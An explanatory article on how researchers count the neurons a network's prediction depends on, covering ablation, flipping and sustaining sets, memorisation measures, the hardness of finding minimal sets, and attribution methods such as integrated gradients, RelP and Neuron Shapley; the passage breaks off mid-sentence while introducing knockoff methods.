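# How many neurons a network's prediction depends on, and what the count says about memorisation and generalisation

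## What does it mean for a prediction to rest on a set of neurons?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an answer by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier in the network, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result, a single number called its activation. Training adjusts the weights over many passes through labelled examples, until the network's answers match the labels. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 8 layers and 60 million adjustable numbers, and later networks are often much larger, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke note in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018).

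Researchers have counted the neurons a single prediction depends on in two ways. They can give a trained classifier a photograph of a cat, switch neurons off until it stops answering "cat", and count how many they switched off. They can also keep only a few neurons on and check whether the classifier still answers "cat". They make these counts partly out of curiosity about how networks work, and partly because the counts might show whether a network got an answer right by learning a pattern that covers the example or by memorising the example itself.

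A count of neurons depends on what a study treats as one neuron, which can be a single number or a whole grid of numbers. Many image classifiers are convolutional, meaning that a layer slides a small filter across the image and records the response at every position. The resulting grid of numbers is called a channel, or feature map. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, switch off a whole channel at once and count it as one unit, as do Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* In language models, a neuron is usually one activation inside a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), the part of each layer that works on one position in the text at a time.

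The last layer produces a score for every possible answer. These scores are the logits. An image classifier has one for each class, a language model one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the highest score wins. The margin is the winner's lead over its strongest rival:

margin = score of the predicted answer − highest score among all the others

The prediction stands while the margin is positive and flips when the margin drops below zero, because another answer then has the highest score. The margin also measures damage better than the winner's score alone, and Oskin (2026) explains why in *Through the Looking Glass*. Many networks rescale their internal state just before the final scores, so removing neurons can inflate all the scores together. A shift common to every score cancels out of the margin.

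Switching a neuron off is called ablation. The experimenter replaces its activation with another value, most simply zero, and runs the rest of the network without retraining it. Other replacement values are also used, and they can change the count of neurons a prediction depends on. The method comes from neuroscience, where silencing one chosen cell in a living brain is technically difficult, as Barrett and colleagues note. In an artificial network it takes a line of code, and the experimenter can then read every other activation.

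### Flipping sets and sustaining sets

For a fixed trained network and input, let V be the set of neurons under test, and let m(R) be the margin of the original answer after ablating a subset R of V. With nothing ablated, the margin m(∅) is positive.

- A set R is a flipping set if m(R) < 0: ablating R changes the prediction.
- A set K is a sustaining set if m(V∖K) > 0: ablating everything in V except K leaves the prediction in place.

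Ignoring exact ties, a set of neurons R flips the answer exactly when the neurons outside R fail to sustain it. This doesn't imply that the smallest flipping set and the smallest sustaining set are similar in size.

The choice of V matters a good deal for sustaining sets because it determines how much of the network the experimenter removes. Oskin keeps a few components at one position in the text and zeroes every other feed-forward unit and attention channel there (attention brings in information from other positions). Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ablate only within the layers that contain their chosen group, and they spare a few neurons that are important on a large share of all inputs. A group that passes the second test therefore does so with far more help from the rest of the network.

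Papers usually call a flipping set "necessary" and a sustaining set "sufficient", but the terms don't always refer to a flip. Shilov and colleagues call a group necessary if ablating it changes the model's probability distribution over next tokens by more than a threshold, even if the top answer stays the same. They call a group sufficient if keeping only that group leaves the distribution nearly unchanged.

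"Smallest" can also mean two things. A set is minimal if no proper subset of it qualifies, and minimum if no smaller set of any kind qualifies. Every minimum set is minimal, but not every minimal set is minimum. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines both for sustaining sets, calling them subset-minimal and cardinally-minimal. It also defines a weaker condition that is easy to mistake for either. A set is locally minimal if it stops qualifying when any single member is removed. The paper's toy example has three components, one that carries the answer and two that cancel each other out. Removing one of the cancelling pair makes the output wrong, but removing both makes it right again. So checking members one at a time can't, in general, show that a set is minimal.

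### An example with six neurons

Suppose there is only one rival answer, and six neurons contribute +4, +3, +2, +1, −3 and −2 to the margin. If these contributions add, the margin is 5, and ablating a neuron to zero removes its contribution from the sum.

| Neurons ablated | Margin left | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | stands |
| +4 | 1 | stands |
| +3, +2 | 0 | tie |
| +4, +3 | −2 | flips |
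| +4, +2 | −1 | flips |
| +3, +2, +1 | −1 | flips |
| all except +1 | 1 | stands |

Removing any single neuron leaves the answer unchanged, since even without the +4 neuron the margin is 1. Removing the first two flips it. However, the +1 neuron alone is enough to sustain the answer. The count is therefore two if it means the fewest neurons whose removal flips the answer, and one if it means the fewest that can sustain it.

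The weakest supporter is enough because the sustaining test also removes the opposing neurons. With −3 and −2 gone, +1 has no opposition to outweigh. Oskin, who runs this test on language models, therefore first checks whether the model gives the same answer with no neurons kept. He sets those predictions aside because they can't be attributed to any kept set. In the example, keeping nothing gives a tie, so the prediction can be attributed to the +1 neuron.

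The table also shows the difference between a minimal set and a minimum one. The set {+3, +2, +1} is minimal because ablating it flips the answer and restoring any one of its members undoes the flip. It isn't minimum, because {+4, +3} and {+4, +2} each flip the answer with only two neurons. A search that stopped at {+3, +2, +1} would report three. A search's flip count, the number of neurons it ablates before the prediction changes, is therefore only an upper bound on the size of the smallest flipping set.

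No neuron belongs to all three flipping sets. Each set is "necessary" in the sense that the rest of the network, as it stands, can't keep the answer without it. But no neuron in the example is necessary in the strict sense of being required for the answer, because the network can lose any one of them and still give the same answer.

Two sets of neurons that each flip the answer when ablated may have no neuron in common. Adding a seventh neuron that contributes −1 lowers the margin to 4, so ablating either {+4, +1} or {+3, +2} now flips the answer. In an additive network, this can happen only when the total support is more than twice the margin. Here the support is 10 and the margin is 4. In the original example the margin was 5, so the support was exactly twice the margin. Non-overlapping sets also occur in real models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*,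 picked groups of 12 neurons in small language models, overwrote all 4,096 subsets of each group in turn, and in many cases found two non-overlapping subsets that each changed the same answer.

Because of the two negative neurons, adding neurons to a set that sustains the answer can break it. The set {+1} sustains the answer, but {+1, −3} has a margin of −2 and doesn't. Hadad and colleagues call a criterion monotonic when enlarging a set that works never breaks it, and they prove that pruning neurons one at a time reaches a minimal set whenever the criterion is monotonic. The criterion in this example is not. They also define a blocking set, which is stricter than a flipping set: once it is removed, no selection from the remaining neurons can sustain the answer. Under a monotonic criterion, flipping sets and blocking sets are the same. Here a blocking set has to contain all four positive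 neurons, since any one of them could sustain the answer alone. For this one prediction, the smallest sustaining set therefore has one neuron, the smallest flipping set has two, and the smallest blocking set has four.

Real networks are not additive. When Oskin removed the strongest contributors to a prediction, the predicted token's score fell by only about half the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components then computed something different. Researchers call this self-repair. The rival class can also change. In a ten-class problem, the margin after ablation may be the lead over a class that was previously far from second place. Still, the example's basic pattern does occur in real networks. Shilov and colleagues describe six neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that favour words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of the six has almost no effect, but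 removing several at once starts to disrupt the prediction, so someone who ablated them one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

### What counts as a memorised example

Everything so far applies to any prediction. To compare memorised predictions with others, one needs a definition of memorising that doesn't itself mention neurons. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, supplies the usual one. Take a training procedure A, a dataset S, and the i-th example in it, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ. Then

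mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S without example i]

Here h is the trained network, and the probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, such as the starting weights. Suppose that 99 of 100 networks trained with a certain photograph label it correctly, and only 10 of 100 trained without it do. The photograph's memorisation value is then 0.89. Feldman treats a label as memorised when the value exceeds some fixed constant, such as 0.5. The value is near zero for examples that networks get right, or get wrong, whether or not they trained on them. Its average over the examples in a dataset, and over the random choice of dataset, equals the expected generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on new data.

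A flip count is a property of a single trained network, whereas mem is a property of a training procedure together with a dataset. Comparing the two assumes that the network treats the example as networks from that procedure typically do.

The definition also takes a great deal of computation to apply. Feldman and Zhang (2020) explain in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that leaving out each example of a 50,000-image dataset in turn, and retraining often enough for a reasonably precise estimate, would take millions of training runs. They instead trained a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and for each example compared the networks trained on it with those that weren't. This takes far fewer runs because the same networks are used for every example. The images with high values were a mixture of unusual pictures and wrongly labelled ones.

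Most studies that count neurons take a shortcut and add the wrong labels themselves. The idea goes back to *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), where image classifiers fitted a training set perfectly even after random labels had replaced all the real ones. Random labels have no connection with the images, so a network that gets them right must have memorised them, and what it learned from them won't help it label new images. With ten classes, its expected accuracy on new data is no better than the 10% that guessing achieves, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains.

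Maini and colleagues use a milder version, in which they change 10% of the training labels to a random wrong class. If a cat photograph is mislabelled "truck", a network trained without that example will hardly ever predict "truck" for it. So if the network trained with the example does predict "truck", the leave-one-out value should be close to 1, and there is no need to run the leave-one-out experiment.

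The drawback of this shortcut is that a planted label contradicts everything else the network learns about cats, whereas much natural memorisation involves no such contradiction. Feldman's argument is about rare, correctly labelled examples, such as the only picture of an unusual kind of bird in a dataset. Memorising that label can raise accuracy on similar birds later, while memorising a wrong label among many ordinary cats isn't needed for accuracy and can do harm. A network may not handle the two in the same way.

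To find the rarities, researchers use the consistency score, or C-score, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduce in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*. The score measures how often networks get an example right when it was not in their training data:

C(x, y) = average over training-set sizes n of Pr[a network trained on n other examples answers y for x]

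In practice they drew 2,000 training sets at each of several sizes, from 10% to 90% of the available data, and tested each network on the examples left out of its training set. In their example of a chair classifier, an ordinary chair scores high because even a small training set contains many similar chairs, while the iron throne scores low however much data there is. Similarly, a learner of English who has never met "kissed" can form it from the past-tense rule, but has to memorise "went". The low scorers in standard image datasets included fallen bottles and a burning forest, but also pictures that were ambiguous or possibly mislabelled, so a low score doesn't prove that an example is atypical but correctly labelled.

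An example's memorisation value is roughly one minus its C-score. The C-score, taken at a single training-set size, is the second term of Feldman and Zhang's memorisation estimate, and the first term is close to 1 because networks usually fit nearly all their training data. Maini and colleagues count examples with C-scores below 0.5 as memorised and repeat several of their experiments on these examples, with no planted errors.

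### Two intuitions about memorised answers

One intuition is that a memorised answer depends on a few dedicated neurons. Jiang and colleagues compare memorising exceptions to building a look-up table, where each fact is stored in its own place and retrieved separately. Maini and colleagues, who found that mislabelled examples flip after fewer removals than clean ones, refer to the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one familiar person. On this view, many neurons support a learned pattern because thousands of training examples have reinforced it, so memorised answers should have smaller flipping sets than clean answers.

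The opposite intuition is that memorisation spreads across more of the network than a general rule does, because a list of exceptions takes longer to describe than a rule. Morcos and colleagues argue that a network which only memorises its labels has a longer minimal description than one which finds the structure in the data, so it should use more of its capacity and more of its units.

These two views conflict less than they seem to, because Morcos and colleagues describe a whole network, while the dedicated-neuron picture concerns a single answer. If thousands of memorised labels each depended on a handful of neurons, together they could take up most of a network. The views do differ on how random and targeted ablation should affect a single memorised answer. If the answer depends on five neurons out of thousands, random ablation of a few neurons will almost always miss them, while a targeted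 search should find them quickly. If it depends weakly on hundreds, random ablation will repeatedly remove some of them, with a small effect each time.

A flip count alone can't show which picture is right, because it also depends on the margin. If a hundred neurons contribute +1 each and ninety-eight contribute −1 each, the margin is 2. Removing any three positive neurons then flips the answer, even though all 198 neurons affected it.

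## How can the smallest set be searched for?

To be sure that a flipping set is the smallest, one has to rule out every smaller set, and n neurons have 2ⁿ subsets. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test one by one, but forty have about a trillion. Oskin makes most of his measurements on a small language model with 46,080 components, counting feed-forward units and attention channels. Testing every pair on a single prediction would take about a billion runs, and every triple about 16 trillion.

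Exhaustive search is still possible within a shortlist, and Yavuz uses it on two-step questions, where a model has to work out one fact to reach another. Yavuz ranks neurons by an estimate of their effect, measures the actual effect of intervening on each of the top 300, and shortlists 12: the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by the estimate. The second six are included because neurons that do little alone may matter in combination. Testing all 4,096 subsets of the shortlist then finds the smallest one that changes the answer, or shows that none does. In 4 of the 32 cases, overwriting all 12 neurons didn't change the answer, and neither did overwriting any smaller subset. The smaller subsets had to be tested separately because overwriting fewer neurons sometimes has a larger effect. The method can't rule out a smaller set that changes the answer using neurons outside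 the shortlist.

Even an algorithm that avoids testing every subset is unlikely to find the smallest set efficiently on every network, including plain networks of fully connected layers. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a sustaining set within a given size limit exists for a given network and input, and that the same is true for flipping sets. One run of the network is enough to check a proposed set, but nobody knows how to find one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe it can't be done.

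The search is still hard when limited to small sets. Trying every set of k neurons out of n takes roughly nᵏ runs. Adolfi and colleagues show that the problems are also W[1]-hard, which makes it unlikely that any algorithm can confine the faster-than-polynomial growth in running time to k. They also rule out fast algorithms that are guaranteed to find a set close to the minimum size, under several standard definitions of "close".

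Less demanding versions of the problem may be easier. If there is no size limit and the set only has to be minimal, not minimum, the difficulty is an open question. A quasi-minimal set, however, is easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues use this term for a sustaining set with at least one member whose removal breaks it. With the neurons in any order, keeping none fails and keeping all works, so at some point along the order, adding a single neuron must turn failure into success. Repeated halving finds such a point in about 16 runs for 46,080 components. The guarantee is very weak, since the set may contain one essential neuron and thousands of useless ones.

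These hardness results concern the worst case. The proofs use networks constructed to encode hard computational problems, and a network trained on photographs or text may be much easier to search. In practice, researchers use heuristics, which quickly find small sets that may not be the smallest.

### Greedy search and ranked lists

The most common heuristic for flipping sets is greedy ablation:

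1. Score every neuron that is still active by how much its ablation would lower the margin.
2. Ablate the neuron with the highest score.
3. Run the network again with every neuron chosen so far ablated.
4. If the margin is below zero, stop and report the flip count.
5. Otherwise go back to step 1 and score the remaining neurons again, with the ablations in place.

If researchers measure each score with a real ablation, choosing ten of 46,080 components to ablate takes about 460,000 runs for one prediction. They therefore usually estimate all the scores at once from activations and gradients. Maini and colleagues do this in a greedy search, with a score designed to also preserve the network's answers on other examples.

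Another method needs less computation because it scores the neurons only once. The experimenter sorts them by score and removes the first, then the first two, then the first three, until the answer flips. Each of these groups from the top of the list is called a prefix. Oskin searches for flipping sets this way, ranking components by their direct contribution to the predicted token's score.

The two methods can give very different counts when one neuron backs up another. Suppose the margin is

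margin = max(a, b) + c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − 0.65

with a = 1, b = 0.7 and each c = 0.2. The margin starts at 0.95. Ablating a lowers it by 0.3, because b takes over. Ablating any one of the c neurons lowers it by 0.2, and ablating b does nothing as long as a is active. A list made at the start therefore puts a first and b last.

| Neurons ablated | Greedy search: latest removal | Margin | Ranked list: latest removal | Margin |
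|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.65 | a | 0.65 |
| 2 | b | −0.05 | c₁ | 0.45 |
| 3 | | | c₂ | 0.25 |
| 4 | | | c₃ | 0.05 |
| 5 | | | b | −0.65 |

Greedy search scores the neurons again after removing a. Neuron b now scores 0.7, so the search removes it next, and the answer flips after two removals. The ranked list still has b at the bottom, so following it takes five removals.

Scoring again doesn't help if two neurons back each other up completely. Change the example to

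margin = max(a, b) + c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − 0.55

with a = b = 1 and each c = 0.1, so that the margin starts at 0.75. Ablating a alone now costs nothing, and neither does ablating b alone. Greedy search therefore removes c₁, c₂ and c₃, which brings the margin down to 0.45. It then has only a and b left to choose from, and both score zero. Removing one of them changes nothing, and removing the other finally takes the margin to −0.55. The flip count is five. Yet removing just a and b would have left a margin of 0.3 − 0.55 = −0.25, which is already a flip. Greedy search looks one removal ahead, and no single removal gives any sign that this pair matters.

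### Restoring neurons afterwards

The experimenter can shrink the set of five ablated neurons by switching them back on one at a time, leaving each one on if the answer stays flipped. Restoring c₁ raises the margin from −0.55 to −0.45, c₂ raises it to −0.35, and c₃ to −0.25, so all three can stay on. Restoring a would bring the margin to 0.75 and undo the flip, so a has to stay off, and the same is true of b. This leaves the pair {a, b} as the ablated set.

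The order of restoration doesn't matter here, because {a, b} is the only minimal flipping set, but in general it does. Suppose a search has ablated all four positive neurons in the earlier example, where six neurons contribute +4, +3, +2, +1, −3 and −2. The margin is then −5. Restoring the weakest first brings back +1 and +2 and leaves two neurons ablated, {+4, +3}, which is a minimum set. Restoring the strongest first brings back +4, after which restoring any other would undo the flip, so three neurons stay ablated, {+3, +2, +1}. Further restoring can't reduce that three to two, because it can only remove neurons from the ablated set, not swap them for stronger ones.

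The guarantee from a pass like this depends on whether the criterion is monotonic, which here means that ablating more neurons never undoes a flip. Hadad and colleagues work out how many tests are needed for the equivalent pruning of sustaining sets. If the criterion is monotonic, testing each of the n components once is enough to reach a minimal set. Otherwise the passes must be repeated until no single component can be removed, which can take on the order of n² tests, and the result is only locally minimal.

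All of these searches give upper bounds on the size of the smallest set. A lower bound would show how much smaller the set could be, and in the monotonic case sustaining sets provide one for flipping sets. A flipping set must contain at least one member of every sustaining set, because any sustaining set left intact would preserve the answer. In the second example with a and b, keeping either a or b alone sustains the answer with a margin of 0.45. Every flipping set must therefore contain both, so the minimum is two and no other pair needs testing.

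Hadad and colleagues reverse this argument to get a lower bound on the size of sustaining sets. They list every set of up to three components whose removal breaks the answer, then compute the smallest set that includes at least one member of each. No sustaining set can be smaller than this one. Computing it is itself NP-complete, but existing solvers often handle it well. In some of their runs on small image classifiers, the set found by deleting components one at a time was the same size as the bound, which proves it was the smallest possible.

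The bound can fail without monotonicity. In the six-neuron example, the same reasoning would put the size of the minimum flipping set at four, the size of the smallest blocking set, but two neurons are enough. Hadad and colleagues avoid this problem with a stricter test. They require the network's scores to stay nearly the same for every combination of values the deleted components could take across a whole region of inputs, instead of replacing those components with zeros. Under suitable conditions on that region, adding a component to the kept set can't break the result, because the test already allowed for the value it now computes.

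Certifying a set against all such replacement values is slow. It took about 90 minutes on average for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, compared with a tenth of a second for an ordinary search with zeros. The verification software can't yet handle the largest current models.

### Why bisection can miss the smallest prefix

Bisection can search a ranked list for the shortest prefix whose removal flips the answer. If removing the first 500 neurons flips it, the next run removes the first 250, and if that doesn't flip it, the run after that removes the first 375. This takes about ten runs, instead of the hundreds needed to test every length. But it reliably finds the shortest prefix only if the answer, once flipped, stays flipped as more neurons are removed.

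It may not stay flipped. Suppose the fourth neuron on a list supports the answer directly, but also feeds a later neuron that supports a rival even more strongly. Removing the first three flips the answer. Removing the fourth as well weakens the rival, and the original answer comes back. The results for each prefix length might then look like this:

| Prefix length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
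|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | stands | stands | flips | stands | stands | flips | flips | flips |

Bisection tests length 4 first. Removing four neurons doesn't flip the answer, so it discards everything shorter. It then tests 6, which flips the answer, and 5, which doesn't, and returns 6. The true minimum is 3. Bisection has found a length at which removing the last neuron flips the answer, but not the shortest such length. This is the same weak guarantee as quasi-minimality, which ensures only that one particular neuron makes the difference.

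Oskin measured how often this happens by testing every prefix length on four language models. In 11 to 28 percent of the predictions that flipped at any length, a longer prefix restored an answer that a shorter one had broken, as in the example. He attributes this to components sharing many of their inputs. Removing one more component changes what the remaining ones compute, as happens in self-repair, so each longer prefix disturbs a network that has already changed.

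The final counts were less affected. Bisection found the true shortest prefix on 84 to 100 percent of predictions, depending on the model, and otherwise gave a number that was too high. Oskin's reported percentages work out to 9 errors in 122 predictions. The largest error was 25 components, on Llama-3.2-1B. Errors this rare barely change a median, so bisection would do little harm in a study that reports only medians. It is unsuitable for comparing individual examples, because an error of 25 components might be larger than the difference between them.

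Oskin therefore tests prefixes of his ranked list in order of length, starting with one component, and stops at the first that flips the prediction. This finds the shortest flipping prefix, but a different selection of components could still be smaller. His ranking measures only what each component writes directly to the output and ignores its influence through later components. He suggests ranking by total influence along all paths instead.

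Another limitation is that some predictions never flip. On his main model, 14 of the 39 predictions in the bisection test did not flip for any prefix he tried removing. He leaves such cases out of his medians and reports how common they are. Because these predictions best resist this kind of removal, leaving them out probably makes the typical count look lower than it is.

### Repair-and-cut search for sustaining sets

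Adding neurons from the top of the ranked list until the answer returns is a poor way to find a sustaining set. On Oskin's main model, keeping only the highest contributors reproduced the answer on just 7 percent of predictions when the number kept was the same as his better search needed. A high contributor often depends on earlier neurons to activate it, and it may contribute little or nothing if the experimenter has zeroed them.

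Oskin also tested sets that keep the high contributors together with everything that feeds them. In a first test on 28 predictions, these sets preserved the answer 54 percent of the time, against 32 percent for equally large sets taken straight from the ranking. With 150 predictions, they did worse than the ranked sets, at 60 percent against 65. Including everything that feeds a few important components apparently fills the set with neurons that do little for the answer.

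Making the set larger doesn't reliably preserve the answer either. When Oskin kept 282 components of Llama-3.2-1B, chosen by tracing these connections, the model gave the same answer on 12 percent of predictions. With 588 components it did so on none, and with 1,724 on 38 percent. A larger set can fail because it includes neurons that work against the answer, as the −3 neuron did in the six-neuron example. Another cause, according to Oskin, is that zeroing most of the activity at a position puts the network in conditions that never occurred in training, so the remaining neurons may produce values they would never produce in the intact model. Keeping more neurons doesn't always bring the network closer to its normal state, because that depends on which neurons the experimenter keeps.

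Oskin settled on a search that adds neurons only where something is missing, then removes any it can. Let S be the set of kept neurons and m(S) the margin when all other neurons at the position are set to zero.

1. **Seed.** Start with the shortest flipping prefix. If no prefix flips the answer, start with the components that together carry 90 percent of the net contribution to its score.
2. **Repair.** While m(S) is zero or less, find the member of S whose contribution has fallen furthest below its level in the intact model. Add the components that supply it, a few at a time, until it contributes again. The prediction itself counts as a member here, and its suppliers are the direct contributors to its score.
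3. **Cut.** Once m(S) is positive, compute the margin that would remain after removing each member alone. Drop the largest group of the most dispensable members that S can lose while keeping the answer, then score the rest again. Stop when S can't lose any single member.

The search is always given the answer it must preserve, so it can show that a small sustaining set exists but can't predict the set in advance. On the main model, it verified a set for only 115 of 150 sampled predictions. When the repair step reached its limit without restoring the model's answer, the sets contained 489 components on average.

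Every set size the search finds is an upper bound on the smallest possible size. The cutting step stops when no single neuron can be removed from the set, so the set is only locally minimal, and a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the network.

The size of the set found doesn't seem to depend on where the search starts. When Oskin started from randomly chosen components instead of the usual seed, the median size was the same, though the search succeeded on 85 percent of predictions rather than 89 percent and took about 50 percent more work. Both runs used the same repair and cutting steps, however, so they could miss the same smaller sets. The choice of method does seem to matter. A simpler search, which kept a prefix and pruned it, gave a median of 16 components, compared with 8 for repair-and-cut, although the two medians come from different selections of predictions.

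For 12-layer models, the search usually needs a few dozen runs of the network. On a 24-layer model, the search still finishes for most predictions, but for a minority it uses up a budget of ten times as many runs and returns only the best bound found by then.

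## How do attribution scores pick out the neurons that matter?

Greedy search and ranked lists both depend on an attribution score, an estimate of how much each neuron contributes to the prediction. Ablating each neuron would take a separate run of the network, so researchers usually estimate all the scores with less computation and ablate only a short list of neurons, as *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes.

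The fast estimates use gradients. A neuron's gradient is the rate at which the margin changes when that neuron's activation changes slightly. Gradients are computed with the backward pass, a procedure already used in training, which works from the output back through the layers. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron in the network.

### Activation times gradient

Suppose a neuron has activation a, and ablation would replace it with r. The simplest score is

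score = (a − r) × ∂m/∂a

where ∂m/∂a is the gradient of the margin. If r is zero, the score is just activation times gradient. A neuron with activation 2 and gradient 1.5 scores 3, meaning that zeroing it should lower the margin by 3. In work on language models, where r often comes from a different input, researchers call this attribution patching.

The estimate is exact if the margin changes at a constant rate all the way from a to r. It can fail badly if the rate varies. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

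f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. Let x be a neuron's activation and f(x) its contribution to the margin. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the neuron's score is zero too. Yet ablating it would lower the margin by 1.

Language models have flat regions of this kind. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that gradients miss important components when attention is saturated, meaning that small changes hardly move the attention weights. Gradients also miss components whose positive and negative effects nearly cancel. To address saturation, the researchers recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only from there on. To break up the cancellation, they randomly drop parts of the backward pass. They also suggest ablating random groups of low-scoring components to check how much the scores have missed.

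*When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes flagging suspect scores and correcting only those, with a second-order term that accounts for curvature. The correction helps where the margin bends smoothly, but it wouldn't help at x = 2 in the example above, where the curvature is also zero.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own solution is to average the gradient over the whole path from r to a:

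IG = (a − r) × ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂a dα, with the gradient taken at r + α(a − r)

In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Its average is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is correct. In practice, researchers approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at a few points. Ten evenly spaced points, from 0.2 to 2, would give a score of 0.8, because the gradient is 1 at only the first four.

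If only one neuron moves along the path, the exact integral equals the effect of ablating it, which a single ablation would measure directly. Moving many neurons together saves computation because the same few backward passes can be used to score them all. The scores then add up to the total change in the margin, a property called completeness, but a neuron's individual score may no longer match the effect of ablating it alone.

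Another example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how integrated gradients can differ from zeroing an input. The function is min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and both inputs increase from zero together. x₁ is smaller at every point on the path and so determines the result, which is why integrated gradients give it a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. But zeroing either input would lower the minimum from 1 to 0.

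Integrated gradients originally scored a network's inputs, and researchers have adapted it to internal neurons in several ways. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes versions that move the network's input from the baseline to its real value, and one that moves the internal activations directly. These versions can give different scores, so the name "integrated gradients" doesn't fully specify how neurons are ranked.

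### RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, change the gradient instead of averaging it. They run the network as usual, but during the backward pass they treat some quantities as constants, fixed at the values they had on this input. These include the attention weights, the number that each normalisation step divides by, and the factor by which a smooth activation function scales its input. The score is then

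RelP = (a − r) × gradient of the margin through this simplified copy

Normalisation shows why this can help. Suppose two neurons have activations a = 4 and b = 3, and the margin is

m = a / √(a² + b²) = 4/5 = 0.8

| | Neuron a | Neuron b |
|---|---|---|
| Actual fall in margin when zeroed | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Activation × gradient | 0.288 | −0.288 |
| RelP | 0.8 | 0 |

The plain gradient underestimates a's contribution because a slight increase in a also increases the divisor, which offsets most of the gain. But when a is zero, the margin is zero whatever the divisor is. RelP holds the divisor at 5, so its gradient for a is 1/5, and 4 × 1/5 gives the correct 0.8. But RelP gives b a score of zero, because b affects the margin only through the divisor. RelP also fails on the flat example, because the max(0, 1 − x) term is switched off at x = 2 and RelP keeps it off.

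Many language models also contain gates, which multiply two numbers. If the numbers are 2 and 3, activation times gradient gives each a score of 6, for a total of 12, though their product is only 6. RelP halves the gradient there, so each scores 3. Arora and colleagues prove that this keeps the total correct from layer to layer. Each score still differs from the effect of ablating that number, because setting either one to zero would remove the whole 6.

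Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the scores with the effects of real interventions on 100 pairs of prompts. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to" with the right name. For the outputs of feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for plain gradients and 0.956 for RelP. RelP improved on plain gradients by less for attention outputs. These scores were for whole blocks, not single neurons.

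Arora and colleagues applied RelP to individual neurons. On subject-verb agreement, it beat integrated gradients in almost all settings, using one backward pass instead of ten. They also tested it on a public benchmark that scores attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. Lower scores mean the selected parts behave more like the full model. On Llama 3.1, RelP and a plain-gradient method both averaged 0.08, against 0.74 for random selection. So RelP's large advantage on GPT-2 Large doesn't hold for every model and type of component.

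### Shapley values

None of these scores deals well with neurons that back each other up. In an earlier example the margin was

margin = max(a, b) + c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − 0.55

with a = b = 1 and each c = 0.1. Greedy search removed five neurons there, although removing just a and b would have been enough.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a neuron's effect over every order in which the neurons could be removed. In half of the orders, a is removed before b, and removing it has no effect. In the other half, b is already gone, and removing a has an effect of 1. The Shapley values of a and b are therefore both 0.5, while each c has a value of 0.1. Ranking the neurons by these values puts a and b first, and removing those two flips the answer.

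Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, brought this method to large image classifiers. If V(S) is the network's performance with only the neurons in S left on, the value of neuron i among n neurons is

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size. The formula gives zero to a neuron that never makes a difference and equal values to two neurons that are always interchangeable. The values of all the neurons add up to the performance of the full network, measured relative to its performance with every neuron removed.

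Computing this exactly would require testing every subset, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders for removing neurons. They stop following an order once the network has lost nearly all its accuracy, and they concentrate further samples on neurons whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain. On a network with 2,976 filters, concentrating the samples cut the number needed by about a factor of ten, and stopping early saved about another factor of ten.

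Neuron Shapley's ranking was tested on Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, by removing filters, which meant replacing each one's output with its average. Removing the top 10 filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. When filters were ranked by conductance, a form of integrated gradients, bringing accuracy down to chance required removing about twice as many as with Neuron Shapley.

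These filters matter to the classifier as a whole, because V was accuracy over many images. V could also be the margin on one image, but the sampling would have to start again for each prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that Shapley values for input features depend on how a network behaves with arbitrary combinations of features missing, and some of those combinations may be very different from anything in its training. The same concern applies when neurons are missing.

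### Selecting neurons with a statistical guarantee

A ranking of neurons doesn't show where to put the cutoff between important and unimportant ones. Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) try to find that cutoff statistically in *NeuCEPT*. They record a network's activations on many images of one class and search each layer for the Markov blanket of the class score. This is the smallest set of neurons whose activations contain all the layer's information about the score.

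Finding the blanket exactly is NP-hard, so they approximate it with a method called Model-X knockoffs:

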